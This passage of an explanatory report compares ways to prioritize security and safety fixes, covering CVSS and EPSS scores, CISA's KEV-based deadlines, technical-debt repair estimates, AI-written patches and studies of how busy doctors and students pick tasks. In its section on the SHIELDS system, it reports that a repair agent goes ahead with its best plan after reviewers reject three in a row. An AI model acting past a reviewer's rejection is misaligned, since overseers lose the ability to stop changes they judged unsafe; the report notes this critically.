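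When Omondi ordered the upgrades by CVSS, they didn't fix the first KEV flaw until step 18 or the last until step 251. Ordering by EPSS fixed the first KEV flaw at step 1. CVSS ordering was slower because three of the five KEV flaws scored only 6.9, 6.5 and 5.3, while 186 flaws outside KEV scored above 8.

Omondi also scored each plan on how early it fixed all five, where 1 means at the first step. EPSS-first scored 0.989 and CVSS-first 0.708. Thirty random orders averaged 0.663, and nearly all fell between 0.519 and 0.831, so CVSS-first was hard to distinguish from a random order.

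Five flaws in four packages are a small sample. EPSS also benefited from hindsight. Omondi used scores from long after CISA had listed at least three of the five flaws, and the version of EPSS that Jacobs and colleagues describe takes KEV membership as an input. Even so, one KEV flaw in a video component had an EPSS score of only 4.8% and came late in the EPSS order. Omondi's planner fixed all five within four steps, but it uses the KEV list to order its work, so it was almost certain to do well on this test.

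### Better ordering or more capacity

A company that fixes flaws in a poor order could try either to improve the order or to fix more flaws. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8* compares the two remedies in a simulation that uses remediation data from 500 firms. Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, produced the report with Kenna Security, which sells software for ranking vulnerabilities by risk.

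The simulation starts with the flaws that each firm had open. It then limits how many the firm can close and applies different ranking rules. The three capacity levels in Empirical Security's *Capacity is King* come from observed firms. A low-capacity firm closes 6.6% of its open flaws a month, the median firm 15.2% and a high-capacity firm 27.1%. The outcome is the firm's "exploitability", a measure of how likely attackers are to exploit its remaining flaws.

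At median capacity, ranking by CVSS did about as well as choosing at random. Empirical Security's *When Headcount Doesn't Help* reports how much each combination improved the outcome at the other two capacity levels.

| Ranking rule | Low capacity (6.6% a month) | High capacity (27.1% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | about 2 times | about 6 times |
| Published attack code first | about 22 times | about 29 times |

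In this simulation, a low-capacity firm that started with flaws that had public attack code did better than a firm with four times its capacity that ranked flaws by CVSS score.

The baseline for these multiples is unclear. Empirical Security and Cyentia describe them as improvements over random patching. If that meant random patching at the same capacity, CVSS would be twice as good as random at low capacity, no better at the median and six times as good at high capacity, which makes little sense. Comparing the rules with each other is therefore safer than relying on any single multiple.

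The study's funding also matters because the findings support the product that Kenna sells. According to Cyentia's page for an earlier report in the series, *Prioritization To Prediction Volume 4*, Kenna commissioned that research and supplied the data. Cisco (2022), which owned Kenna by then, calls volume 8 "Kenna's latest report". In Cisco's *How Exploit Intel Makes You Less Vulnerable*, Kenna's co-founder uses the findings to recommend the kind of software Kenna sells.

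A more serious problem is that the simulation measures success with EPSS, which Kenna and Cyentia helped to develop. EPSS gives flaws higher scores when attack code for them has been published, so fixing those flaws will lower a firm's EPSS-based exploitability almost by construction. The simulation shows that fixing them first reduces predicted exploitation far more than following CVSS does, but not how many break-ins either order would have prevented.

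The studies agree on the direction of the gap but not on its size. CVSS looks no better than chance in the Kenna simulation and barely better in Omondi's five cases, but it did about twice as well as chance in the 2023 test and better than that in both of Martinuz and Ceravolo's tests. Martinuz and Ceravolo's study deserves the most weight here because it scored every flaw 30 days after publication, when a team would have little history to go on, and counted only flaws that entered KEV later. Severity scores therefore seem to be a weak but not useless guide to which flaws attackers will use.

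### Technical severity and expected harm

All of these tests measure whether attackers exploited a flaw, or probably would, and none measures the damage. CVSS Base scores are meant to describe how bad a flaw is, not to predict whether attackers will exploit it. Even a perfect ranking by damage would do no better than chance in these tests if attackers were no more likely to exploit the most damaging flaws than any others. The results are good evidence against ranking by technical severity alone, but not against ranking by expected harm, which is severity multiplied by likelihood.

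Suppose two flaws affect the customer-service company. An attack through the first would do 10,000 points of damage, and its chance of exploitation over the next 30 days is 0.1%. An attack through the second would do 2,000 points, with a chance of 50%. For simplicity, take these as the chances of a successful attack on this company. Shaffer and Voicu's formula for turning a 30-day probability into a daily rate gives harm rates of

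first flaw: 10,000 × 0.000033 = 0.33 points per day

second flaw: 2,000 × 0.0231 = 46 points per day

Severity-first triage puts the first flaw ahead of the second, although the second causes more than a hundred times as much expected harm each day. Ranking by harm rate would put the first flaw ahead only if an attack through it did about 700 times as much damage as an attack through the second.

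Likelihood matters so much here because it varies widely. Cisco reports that 62% of vulnerabilities had less than a 1% chance of exploitation, while 5% had more than a 10% chance. CVSS scores cluster near the top of their scale, so the scores of flaws a team would consider urgent may differ by only a point or two. As with the ratio rule and bad estimates, more can go wrong when a rule ignores the quantity that varies more.

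But actual losses can also vary enormously, and CVSS captures little of that variation. The same flaw might expose a lunch menu at one company and every customer's medical history at another. A score of 9.8 also does not mean twice the damage of a 4.9, so multiplying a CVSS score by an EPSS probability does not give a harm rate. A team has to supply its own estimate of the loss.

Severity scores can still help once a team has considered how likely exploitation is. Shimizu and Hashimoto first select flaws that are in KEV or have an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, then treat only those with a CVSS score of 7 or more as urgent. They tested this rule on 28,377 CVEs, using security vendors' reports to identify the exploited ones. The rule covered 85.6% of the exploited CVEs, was 18 times as efficient as ranking by CVSS, and cut the urgent workload by about 95%. These figures may be somewhat too favorable,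 because all the EPSS and KEV data came from a single date, and some of the attacks may already have influenced the data by then.

### How CISA sets deadlines

The US government now uses a rule of this mixed kind. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 26-04* (BOD 26-04), issued on 10 June 2026, sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies. It uses four criteria, each with two possible values: exposed to a public network or not, in KEV or not, automatable or not, and partial or total control after a successful attack.

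CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE. The agency itself has to answer the question about exposure, because the answer depends on where it has put the system.

The four answers combine in sixteen ways. The deadlines below follow the full decision table in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, the security centre that maintains the underlying method.

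| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not in KEV, not exposed** | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Not in KEV, exposed** | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| **In KEV, not exposed** | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| **In KEV, exposed** | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |

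"Check" means the agency must also examine the system for signs that an attacker has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

Total control is the table's closest equivalent to high technical severity, and it does not shorten a deadline on its own. A flaw that gives an attacker total control can wait for the next upgrade if it is not in KEV, outsiders cannot reach the system and nobody can automate the attack. If outsiders can reach the system, a team must fix the same flaw within 14 days, compared with 60 days for a flaw that gives partial control. Severity therefore matters more when an attack is more likely, much as it does when a team multiplies severity by likelihood.

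A KEV listing has the strongest effect. The other three answers can combine in eight ways. A listing shortens the deadline in seven of them and adds a check for intruders in the eighth. Moving from partial to total control shortens the deadline in only four of eight cases.

The directive updates and merges two older ones. BOD 19-02 covered systems reachable from the internet. BOD 22-01 created KEV in 2021 and, according to Shimizu and Hashimoto, typically gave agencies two to three weeks to fix a new entry. The new table gives agencies at most 14 days to fix a KEV flaw, and in some cases three. CISA argues that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack.

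The table's structure comes from an older method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CISA and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019, and CISA developed its own version the next year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Releases SSVC Guide to Help Companies Prioritize Vulnerabilities*. SSVC takes the user through a short decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score. A team therefore doesn't have to choose among thousands of flaws tied at 9.8, although it still has to order flaws that share a deadline.

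CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists the five questions in the agency's earlier tree: exploitation status, technical impact, whether an attack is automatable, mission prevalence and the impact on public well-being. The directive keeps automation and technical impact, uses KEV for exploitation status and adds a question on exposure. It drops the two about the consequences for the organisation's mission and the public. That makes the table easier to apply, because CISA can answer most of its questions centrally. But two equally exposed systems with the same flaw get the same deadline, even if one handles benefit payments and the other room bookings.

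None of the four questions is about effort, but effort may partly explain the longest deadline. A fix made during a planned rebuild probably takes much less extra work than the same fix made on its own.

VulnCheck's *CISA BOD 26-04* notes that the deadlines start to bind agencies 180 days after the directive's publication, which is 7 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether agencies can meet them or whether they will prevent attacks. The directive shows what CISA thinks of ranking by severity alone, but it does not independently test the alternative.

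### Gaps in the record of attacks

Any rule that relies on past exploitation is limited by gaps in the record. In the 2023 test, KEV included only 5.9% of the flaws for which sensors detected exploitation attempts. A team that fixed only KEV flaws would have been efficient, since 53.2% of the flaws it fixed were targeted, but it would have left most of the targeted flaws open. The 5.9% figure probably overstates KEV's omissions, because the sensors also count failed attempts and scans by researchers, while CISA requires clear evidence of exploitation before it lists a flaw.

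Jacobs and colleagues explain that the sensors also miss attacks, because they recognize only those for which someone has written a detection signature. Most sensors sit at the edge of a network, facing the internet, so they are poor at detecting attacks that begin on a machine inside the network or that target medical devices and industrial equipment. The data probably represent mass exploitation well. But a company whose records would interest a patient, well-funded attacker has less reason to trust the data, because an attack on a single target may never reach a sensor.

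KEV's dates are also incomplete, because they record when CISA added a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. When Martinuz and Ceravolo count a flaw as not exploited, they know only that CISA did not list it during their 180 days.

Patching may distort the record further. If many companies rush to patch flaws with a score of 9.8, attackers have fewer targets left and may turn to other flaws. The flaws scored 9.8 would then look harmless in the data partly because companies patched them quickly. None of these studies measures this effect. If it is large, severity scores are more useful than the tests suggest, and a general move away from them would make high-scoring flaws more attractive to attackers.

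A flaw with no record of attacks should therefore get a low but nonzero estimated likelihood. If the team sets the likelihood to zero, the harm rate is also zero however much damage the flaw could do, and an overloaded team will never fix it. At a 0.1% chance over 30 days, a flaw that could do a million points of damage has a harm rate of about 33 points a day, more than twice that of the vulnerable library in the example. EPSS and KEV cover only flaws with a CVE, so the team has to estimate the likelihood of the others itself, including the uncapped refunds and the prompt injection.

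## How well can the effort of a fix be estimated, and does ranking by it work?

The ratio rule also needs an estimate of how long each fix will take, which triage research has studied less than severity. In the triage process that Zhao and colleagues drew from 234 papers, prioritization means rating an issue's severity and classifying its type, neither of which involves estimating effort. More evidence comes from research on technical debt, meaning shortcuts in software that make later changes take more work until someone repairs them.

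### Principal and interest

In the debt metaphor, the principal is the effort needed to repair a shortcut, and the interest is the ongoing loss until it is repaired, such as the extra hours developers spend each time they work around clumsy code. For a safety finding, the principal is the effort of the fix and the interest is the harm rate.

Dividing interest by principal gives an interest rate, so a team using the ratio rule first fixes the debt with the highest rate, while an effort-first team starts with the smallest principal.

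Technical debt is an imperfect analogy for safety gaps because it mostly creates extra work when developers change the affected code. A badly written module that nobody touches causes few problems, but an open finding in an agent can do harm on any day the agent runs. In both cases, the consequences of waiting can eventually outweigh the effort of the repair. *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020) describes how the extra work caused by old debt (the interest) can exceed the work needed to fix it (the principal) and severely slow development.

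The effort of the fix itself can also grow with delay. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, analysed time logs from 35 industrial projects at three organisations. At an avionics organisation, a defect took an average of 0.09 hours (about five minutes) to fix during a developer's own code review, but 3.94 hours in system testing. At an organisation that made business software, the averages were 0.09 and 0.15 hours. The effort of a late fix therefore varies greatly between organisations. Defects that survive until system testing may also have been harder to fix from the start, so the logs do not show how much effort delay adds to fixing any one defect.

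A team that keeps recalculating its ratios can end up postponing a fix just because it has become more work. Suppose colleagues build new features on top of the uncapped refund tool (A), and the fix grows from 8 days to 16. Its ratio falls from 5 to 2.5, which puts it behind the unclear wording (D), although uncapped refunds do as much harm as before. A team that expects this should treat the extra eight days as a reason not to wait, and cap the refunds before the new features go in.

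### Estimated and actual repair times

SonarQube, a widely used program that checks source code against rules, estimates the repair time for every violation it finds. The estimate is usually a constant or a simple formula. For example, the estimate for one rule about overly complex code is five minutes plus one minute for each point of complexity above a threshold, according to *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software*. SonarQube adds up these times and reports the total as the system's technical debt. It doesn't estimate the interest, which is the extra work caused by leaving a violation unfixed, and only gives each violation one of five severity labels, from Info to Blocker.

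*On the diffuseness of technical debt items and accuracy of remediation time* (Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues, 2020) compared these estimates with the time 81 final-year students needed to fix 3,636 violations in 21 open-source Java projects. The actual time was within 25% of the estimate for only 23% of fixes, and within 50% for 35%. Most estimates were too high, and they were furthest off for larger jobs.

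| SonarQube's estimate | Fixes | Average difference between actual time and estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | 2,492 | 20% less |
| Over 10 and up to 20 minutes | 947 | 50% less |
| Over 20 and up to 30 minutes | 173 | 56% less |
| More than 3 hours | 23 | 89% less |

The paper's formula divides each error by the actual time, but some of the published values would be impossible if calculated that way, so the table lists the values as shares of the estimated time.

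These errors inflate the estimates for large jobs more than for small ones, so they can change the order of fixes, which a uniform overestimate would not. Suppose one fix is estimated at 5 minutes and takes 4, and another is estimated at 25 minutes and takes 11. If the longer fix prevents four times as much harm, it should go first, because it prevents more harm per minute of actual work. A team going by the estimates would do the shorter fix first.

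*How long do Junior Developers take to Remove Technical Debt Items?* (Lenarduzzi, Mandić and colleagues, 2020) found even larger overestimates. In the study, 185 students in Finland and Serbia repaired violations in code they had written themselves. Most fixes took no more than half the estimated time, and some took a twentieth. In the Finnish group, however, 19 of the 104 types of violation that students fixed took longer than estimated.

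Both studies may understate the work a company would face. The students may have chosen quick repairs where a senior developer would have looked for the cause. Those in Baldassarre and colleagues' study picked which violations to fix, and their logs left out the time to run the tests and scan the code again. SonarQube also estimated that 99% of the 28,436 violations in those 21 projects would take half an hour or less to fix, so the results provide little evidence about a thirty-day redesign.

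Ranking by ratio can work with fairly poor estimates when the findings' ratios are far apart. The library update would have to take more than seven days, instead of one, before the prompt injection should go ahead of it. The missing rate limit (F) and the uncapped refunds are much closer, with ratios of 6 and 5. If the rate limit took three days instead of two, the refunds should have gone first, but the mistake would worsen the result by only 24 points out of more than 3,000. Errors of this size most often reorder findings whose ratios are nearly equal, where the order matters least.

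### SonarQube's severity labels and later faults

SonarQube's documentation defines a Blocker as a bug with a high probability of affecting the software in use, and Info as "just a finding". If the labels work as intended, code with Blocker violations should cause more trouble later than code with Info violations.

Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi (2019), in *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults*, tested this on 33 Java projects run by the Apache Software Foundation. They took a snapshot of each project every 180 days and counted how often developers later changed each class (a unit of Java code) and how often they fixed faults in it. Just over half of the about 201,000 classes had at least one violation.

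Classes with violations differed from clean ones by 0.06 in the number of changes and by only 0.005 in the number of faults, on a scale where 0 means no difference between two groups and 1 means no overlap. The severity labels did little to separate harmless violations from serious ones. Info, the lowest level, had the largest difference in later changes at 0.14, followed by Blocker at 0.10. Blocker had the largest difference in faults, but at 0.07 it was still negligible. Only one of the 36 rules that SonarQube classed as bugs was associated with more faults.

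Faults were rare in these projects, so differences are hard to detect, and a count of faults would miss a security hole that nobody had noticed. Still, a team that divided SonarQube's severity level by its estimated repair time would be dividing one weak estimate by another. The team could at least check the repair times against its own logs within weeks.

### Which debts developers repay

*Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (2020) found that developers repaid an average of 71.7% of the technical debt they recorded in issue trackers. The people who had identified the debt did 47.7% of the repayment, and those who had created it did 44.0%. This suggests that repayment depends partly on having someone available who already understands the problem.

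The median repayment took 25 hours and the average took 872 hours, or about 36 days, presumably in calendar time rather than hours of work. Half the repaid debts were gone within about a day, and the much higher average means that a minority stayed open for months or longer. Digkas, Lungu and colleagues observed developers in Apache projects repaying some debt on the day it arose and some ten years later (*How Do Developers Fix Issues and Pay Back Technical Debt*).

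Repayment of technical debt is also concentrated. Lenarduzzi and colleagues summarize a study of 57 Apache Java projects in which a small number of issue types accounted for the largest share of repayment. *Evolution of technical debt remediation in Python* found that testing was among the areas that took most of the repayment effort in 44 Apache Python projects. Problems that call for redesign seem to be fixed less often. Lenarduzzi and colleagues also cite a finding that developers never removed close to 80% of "code smells", which are signs of poor design. The smells that did disappear were removed when developers deleted the code containing them, not through restructuring.

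This pattern fits effort-first triage, but it could have other causes. Developers may fix some types most often because they are common or because they slow down daily work. The Finnish students offer a more direct comparison, since they all worked from lists of open violations. They fixed 88% of the Info violations and 52% of the Blockers. They were told to resolve as many as they could, which gave them good reason to start with the quick fixes.

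### Whether severe flaws take more work

The case against effort-first triage is strongest if the worst flaws also take the most effort to fix. *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation Using Source Code Metrics* (Mashhadi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) provides indirect evidence that they often don't. The researchers calculated ten measures of size, complexity and readability for each of 3,358 buggy methods (small blocks of code that each do one job) from 19 Java projects.

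The measures distinguished buggy methods from sound ones well, since buggy methods tended to be longer and more complex, but they hardly distinguished severe bugs from minor ones. In each of the paper's two datasets, the difference between the most and least severe groups was negligible for eight of the ten measures and small for the other two.

Security bugs can be severe even in simple code. One short, simple method in the study by Mashhadi and colleagues does little more than check whether a user has permission to open a path, but a mistake in it could let in an intruder. A long method full of nested conditions, by contrast, may only draw part of a screen. The researchers read 60 bugs closely and found seven security bugs among 30 severe bugs in simple methods, and three among 30 minor bugs in complex methods.

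Those counts cannot show how common severe but simple security bugs are, because the researchers deliberately sampled cases where severity and complexity disagreed. Complexity is also a poor measure of effort. Correcting a short permission check may require changing every program that relies on it, and a bug in a complicated method may take only one new line to fix.

The student study in Finland measured repair time itself, which did not rise steadily with severity. Its totals work out to about 2.2 minutes per Blocker fix, 3.4 per fix at the middle level (Major) and 1.9 per fix at the lowest. However, there were only 30 Blocker fixes, and all the jobs were small.

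The running example has the opposite pattern, with the two most harmful findings also taking the longest to fix. If its six harm rates were instead assigned to the six fixes at random, effort-first would close the most severe finding on about day 10 on average, rather than on day 42. Averaged over every possible assignment, total harm would be about 1,180 points under the ratio rule, which gives the best order, 1,322 under effort-first (12% more) and 1,705 under severity-first (44% more).

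If severity and effort are only weakly related, effort-first triage does less damage than critics fear, at least on a list the team can finish. Many severe findings get fixed early because they are easy. But a severe finding that needs thirty days of work still has to wait, and it may never be fixed if the team is overloaded.

A flaw that has been open for a long time is not necessarily hard to fix. Technical debt may last ten years because the repair is enormous, because nobody owns the code, or because the shortcut causes no trouble. A team that assumes old findings are hard to fix could keep postponing a job that would take an afternoon.

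### Inspecting the smallest changes first

Research on defect prediction has tried a similar ranking. It aims to tell reviewers which recent code changes are most likely to contain a mistake. If changes are ranked by likelihood alone, reviewers start with the biggest ones, which take longest to read. Effort-aware defect prediction instead ranks changes by expected defects per line, which is Smith's rule with lines of code as the effort. In a very simple version, reviewers inspect the smallest changes first.

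Suppose a reviewer has time to read 1,000 lines. Large changes have 500 lines each and a 50% chance of containing a defect, while small ones have 20 lines each and a 5% chance. On average, the reviewer should find one defect by reading two large changes, or 2.5 by reading fifty small ones.

However, nineteen out of twenty small changes have nothing wrong with them. A reviewer who starts with these meets many false alarms before finding a defect and may stop trusting the list. The reviewer also has to understand fifty separate pieces of work instead of two. If each switch between changes takes as long as reading 50 lines, the same amount of time covers about 14 small changes and finds 0.7 defects, while reviewing large changes finds 0.9. The two orders find the same number of defects when a switch takes as long as reading about 33 lines.

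Every safety fix takes a similar minimum amount of work, because someone has to understand the problem, test the result and release it. Suppose the company's half-day estimate for the unclear wording covers only rewriting the sentence, and each of the six fixes needs another half day for testing and release. The wording's ratio then drops from 3 to 1.5, which puts it behind the prompt injection, whose ratio barely changes. A team that leaves this work out of its estimates will overrate its smallest fixes the most. Testing and releasing several small fixes together can save some of the time.

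Counting defects per line also leaves out severity. For safety work, reviewers would have to weight each expected defect by its harm before they could use the ranking to decide which changes to read first.

### What AI-written fixes change

An AI model can write a patch in minutes, but review, regression testing (checking that nothing else has broken) and rollout still take time. If writing the patch took two of the eight days for the uncapped refunds, six days of work would remain even if the model wrote it instantly. The half day for the unclear wording might shrink to an hour.

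Uneven savings like these change the order of fixes. The ratio for refunds would rise from 5 to 6.7, while the ratio for wording would rise from 3 to 12, second only to the library's. Even a team that follows the ratio rule would then do more of its easy fixes first, and rightly, because an hour's work delays the other fixes very little. This depends on review actually taking an hour.

Direct evidence on how much time AI saves is limited. *SHIELDS*, the 2026 system in which AI agents tighten operating system settings, cites a vendor's estimate that doing this work manually takes about 16 hours per server each year, but it does not measure how many of those hours the agents save. It also summarizes a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues of people repairing vulnerabilities with help from a language model. The model sometimes shortened the work, but some of its proposed solutions were too generic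 or too difficult to validate.

SHIELDS also automates part of the checking. Two reviewing agents assess each plan, and a new scan then shows whether the finding is gone. One of the reviewers also has instructions to check that critical services still run. Neither yet considers the particular software the machine is there to run, so somebody still has to test that. The repair agent has instructions to carry out its best plan if the reviewer rejects three in a row, so a rejected plan can still go ahead.

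SHIELDS also sets some findings aside before any repair begins. A fixed filter removes every rule about disk partitions and file systems, because a wrong change could destroy data or stop the machine from starting. A triage agent then sorts the remaining findings into those that are safe to fix automatically, those that need a person and those that are too dangerous. The agent sorts by the danger of the fix, so the design is not strictly effort-first. But danger and effort will often overlap, since a dangerous fix needs backups, careful testing and a person's attention.

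The best model fixed 110 of 150 findings (73%) on the largest test machine, 32 of 60 (53%) on the medium one and 4 of 13 (31%) on the smallest. *SHIELDS* suggests that the larger machines had more easy, mechanical findings, such as file permissions and package upgrades. If so, the success rate depends as much on the mix of findings as on the agents' skill. The paper does not report how severe the 40 unfixed findings on the largest machine were. Most of the models were open-weight and well behind the strongest now available, so better models may fix more of the findings that passed the filter.

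An older tool chooses which violations to fix more openly by whether it can repair them. Etemadi, Harrand and colleagues (2021), in *Sorald*, describe a program that fixes SonarQube violations with hand-written templates instead of an AI model. Of the 153 bug rules they analysed, they judged 77 fully fixable this way, 20 partly fixable and 56 not fixable, and they built templates for ten. In 161 software projects, the program found 1,759 violations of those ten rules and discarded the 452 that its templates could not handle. It repaired 852 of the rest, which is 65% of those it attempted and 48% of those it found.

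Etemadi and colleagues argue that such a tool helps developers mainly with large numbers of chores, and only if reviewing and merging a patch takes less time than making the fix by hand. They also sent 29 of the patches to project maintainers and concluded from the responses that automated contributions should be short and simple and should focus on the more severe violations.

A high repair rate can therefore hide how much harm remains. If an automated system fixed findings C, D, E and F in the running example, it would clear two-thirds of the list but remove only 29 of the 129 points of daily harm.

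Whether this amounts to effort-first triage depends on what the engineers do in the meantime. If the system needed none of their time, they could start on the uncapped refunds immediately and then fix the prompt injection, finishing on day 38. Total harm would fall from 3,019 points under the ratio rule to about 2,600. If reviewing and testing the four patches took the engineers the same four days as fixing the problems themselves, they would gain nothing.

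## What stays open when findings arrive faster than fixes?

In the running example, a team that works effort-first under overload never reaches its four most harmful findings. It is harder to tell how often this happens in real teams. Patching records show which serious flaws companies leave open, and studies of doctors, auditors and students show which jobs busy people pick first, but none of these sources covers both for the same team.

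### Known-exploited flaws that stay open

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report pools data from police forces, security firms and emergency response teams. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. The edition also examines how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws listed in KEV as known to be exploited. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives the main figures.

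| | Previous year | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of KEV flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| KEV flaws the median organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |

These flaws would be near the top of any ranking by likelihood of attack, yet organisations did not fully fix about three quarters of them. Over the same period, the share of network intrusions that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31%, counting only cases where the attackers' way in was known.

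Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, and the figures fit that explanation. Both 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 come to about 4.2, so a typical organisation may have completely fixed about four KEV flaws each year while its list grew from 11 to 16. This estimate is rough because it multiplies an overall share by a median, but a team with fixed capacity would show the same steady number of fixes.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi) describes more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts a flaw once for each machine it affects, and tracks the share of these instances still open each week after CISA adds the flaw to its list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). On day 28, 27% were still open in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The 2025 share leveled off at 9%, or about 47 million instances that companies had no near-term prospect of closing.

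Qualys recorded 295.8 million KEV instances in 2024 and 527.3 million in 2025. Applying the survival figures to those totals gives about 216 million instances closed by day 28 in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025. Companies closed 59% more instances, but the total grew by 78%, so the number still open on day 28 more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million.

Companies also patched more instances of flaws before CISA added those flaws to its KEV catalog. The number rose 30% in a year to 63.7 million, but these early fixes fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total.

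Qualys also reports a median of nine days from detection to closure, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because the two medians measure different things. If automatic updates repair a flaw on 950 of a company's 1,000 laptops within nine days, most instances close quickly, but the flaw is not fully fixed until someone finds and updates the last 50.

Abbasi concludes that no gradual increase in staff or tools can close the gap, and that companies need automated repair. Qualys sells products for automated repair, and its own figures show capacity rising quickly, though more slowly than the load. Some of the extra load may also come from Qualys scanning more machines, and the analysis does not separate this from growth in the number of flaws.

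Neither dataset shows that serious flaws stayed open because teams did easy fixes first. To test that, researchers would need to know how much work each open flaw required and what the team fixed instead. A company may leave a KEV flaw open because the patch means shutting down a critical system, because the vendor has stopped issuing patches, or because nobody knows the machine exists. Effort alone also can't explain why some small jobs wait a long time. Changing a password takes minutes, but in Verizon's data on outside suppliers, half of the findings about weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took close to eight months to fix, according to Help Net Security.

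### What busy people choose to do first

The best-known evidence that people turn to easy work under pressure comes from a hospital emergency department on the US East Coast. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) analysed two years of records covering more than 90,000 visits. A nurse rated the acuity of each patient's condition, and doctors then chose their next patient from a shared queue. The researchers counted low-acuity patients as easy. Because patients arrive at random, the mix of patients in the queue does not depend on how busy any one doctor is, so the researchers could compare the same doctor's choices under light and heavy loads.

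In the working paper, the odds that a doctor would choose an easy patient next rose by 18% for each extra patient already in their care. Fast Company, reporting on a later version of the study, gives a smaller effect, an 8% higher chance per extra patient.

*Task Selection and Workload*, in its published form, uses six years of data and finds that doctors' preference for easy patients was associated with lower output after adjusting for case complexity. Without that adjustment, doctors who favoured easy patients seemed to treat more people per shift, because those patients leave sooner. Doing easier work was also associated with less improvement in speed as doctors gained experience.

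The working paper's long-run figure compares two groups of doctors, split by how strongly they turned to easy patients under load. The half with the stronger tendency took 5.6% longer per patient, after adjusting for difficulty. The figure does not follow doctors over time, although people often summarize the result as a gain now and a loss later. Choosing easy work may have given these doctors less practice on hard cases, as KC and colleagues suggest, or doctors who were already slower may have chosen easy patients to keep up.

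The paper also includes a laboratory study, which deserves no weight here. Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, handled its data collection and analysis, and the other three never had the raw data, according to *Task Selection And Workload*, a Many Co-Authors page where Gino's co-authors record where their data came from. Gino took no part in collecting or analysing the hospital data.

In this hospital, the easy patients were also the less urgent ones, so a doctor who chose them left sicker people waiting. The study measured speed and revenue and did not report whether anyone's health suffered. In software, easy problems are less consistently minor, so an engineer who chose them would sometimes fix a serious flaw early. The doctors also looked after several patients at once. A doctor who already has six may have good reason not to take on a seventh who needs constant attention, and an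 engineer halfway through two redesigns might reasonably avoid a third.

Doctors in another emergency department showed a similar pattern. In *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, Chang and Obermeyer (2020) studied 294,915 visits and found that doctors differed widely in which patients they selected. Late in their shifts, doctors tended to see younger, healthier people with well-defined complaints such as a wound or a cough, according to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the study. These preferences disappeared when a doctor worked alone and had nobody to leave the other patients to. The closest parallel on an engineering team is a shared list of findings from which everyone picks their own work.

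Evidence from radiology suggests that choosing which task to do next can itself slow work down. Ibañez and colleagues (2017), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, used 2.4 million diagnoses by doctors who could read the scans in their queues out of order. Doctors grouped similar scans and brought forward those they expected to finish fastest. Because the software had assigned scans to queues at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of reordering separately from that of having an awkward set of scans. Reordering made doctors less productive, and putting the shortest scans first was particularly harmful. Health Imaging's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* reports that reading times rose by 13%, and that keeping to the original order would have saved the practice 2,494 hours a year.

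This result is compatible with scheduling theory, in which shortest-first gives the lowest average wait, because the theory assumes that choosing a job takes no time. KC and colleagues suggest that the radiologists lost time searching their queues for the next scan. Reading a scan is quick, so even a short search adds noticeably to it. Ten minutes spent choosing among findings matters little before an eight-day fix to a refund tool, but it is twice as long as a five-minute configuration change. The radiology result therefore applies to a long list of tiny fixes and much less to redesigns.

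Pay can also draw people towards the wrong work. Remote radiologists often earn a set amount per scan, however long it takes to read. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes an analysis of more than 2.1 million scans read by 115 radiologists between 2014 and 2017. Radiologists picked up low-priority scans sooner when they paid well for the work involved, and higher-priority scans were then more likely to be late. Most of the delay fell on medium-priority scans, according to WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays with how* (2023), for example when a patient could not go home until someone had read the scan. The radiologists did not neglect the most urgent cases.

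These radiologists were in effect following a ratio rule that used pay instead of harm. Engineers are rarely paid per fix, but a manager who judges a team by the number of findings it closes creates the same incentive. Every closed finding earns the same credit, so the shortest jobs earn the most credit per day of effort. A team that maximizes this rate will work effort-first regardless of its written policy.

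In *The psychology of task management*, Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020) test more directly whether people depart from the ratio rule. Students had fifteen minutes to look up apartment prices and could choose from fifteen small tasks and fifteen large ones. A small task required three pieces of data and earned 1 point, while a large task required nine and earned 4, which is a third more points per piece of data. Nobody had time to finish all thirty tasks, and points earned students entries in a prize draw.

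The researchers randomly assigned one group to start with small tasks and another to start with large ones. The small-task group averaged 8.8 points and the large-task group 15.2, a much bigger difference than the pay per item can explain. The large-task group also found more data, 34 pieces against 26, perhaps because they spent less time opening new tasks and finding their place in the price list.

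When students could choose freely, 22 of 41 started with a small task, which is consistent with chance. In a second experiment, 89 of 136 (65%) did, which chance is unlikely to explain. Rusou and colleagues call this the "smaller tasks trap", though the name fits what students did next better than their first choice. In the second experiment, small tasks made up 84% of all tasks completed by students who started small, compared with 21% for those who started large. The students who started small also earned fewer points, 7.7 on average against 11.3.

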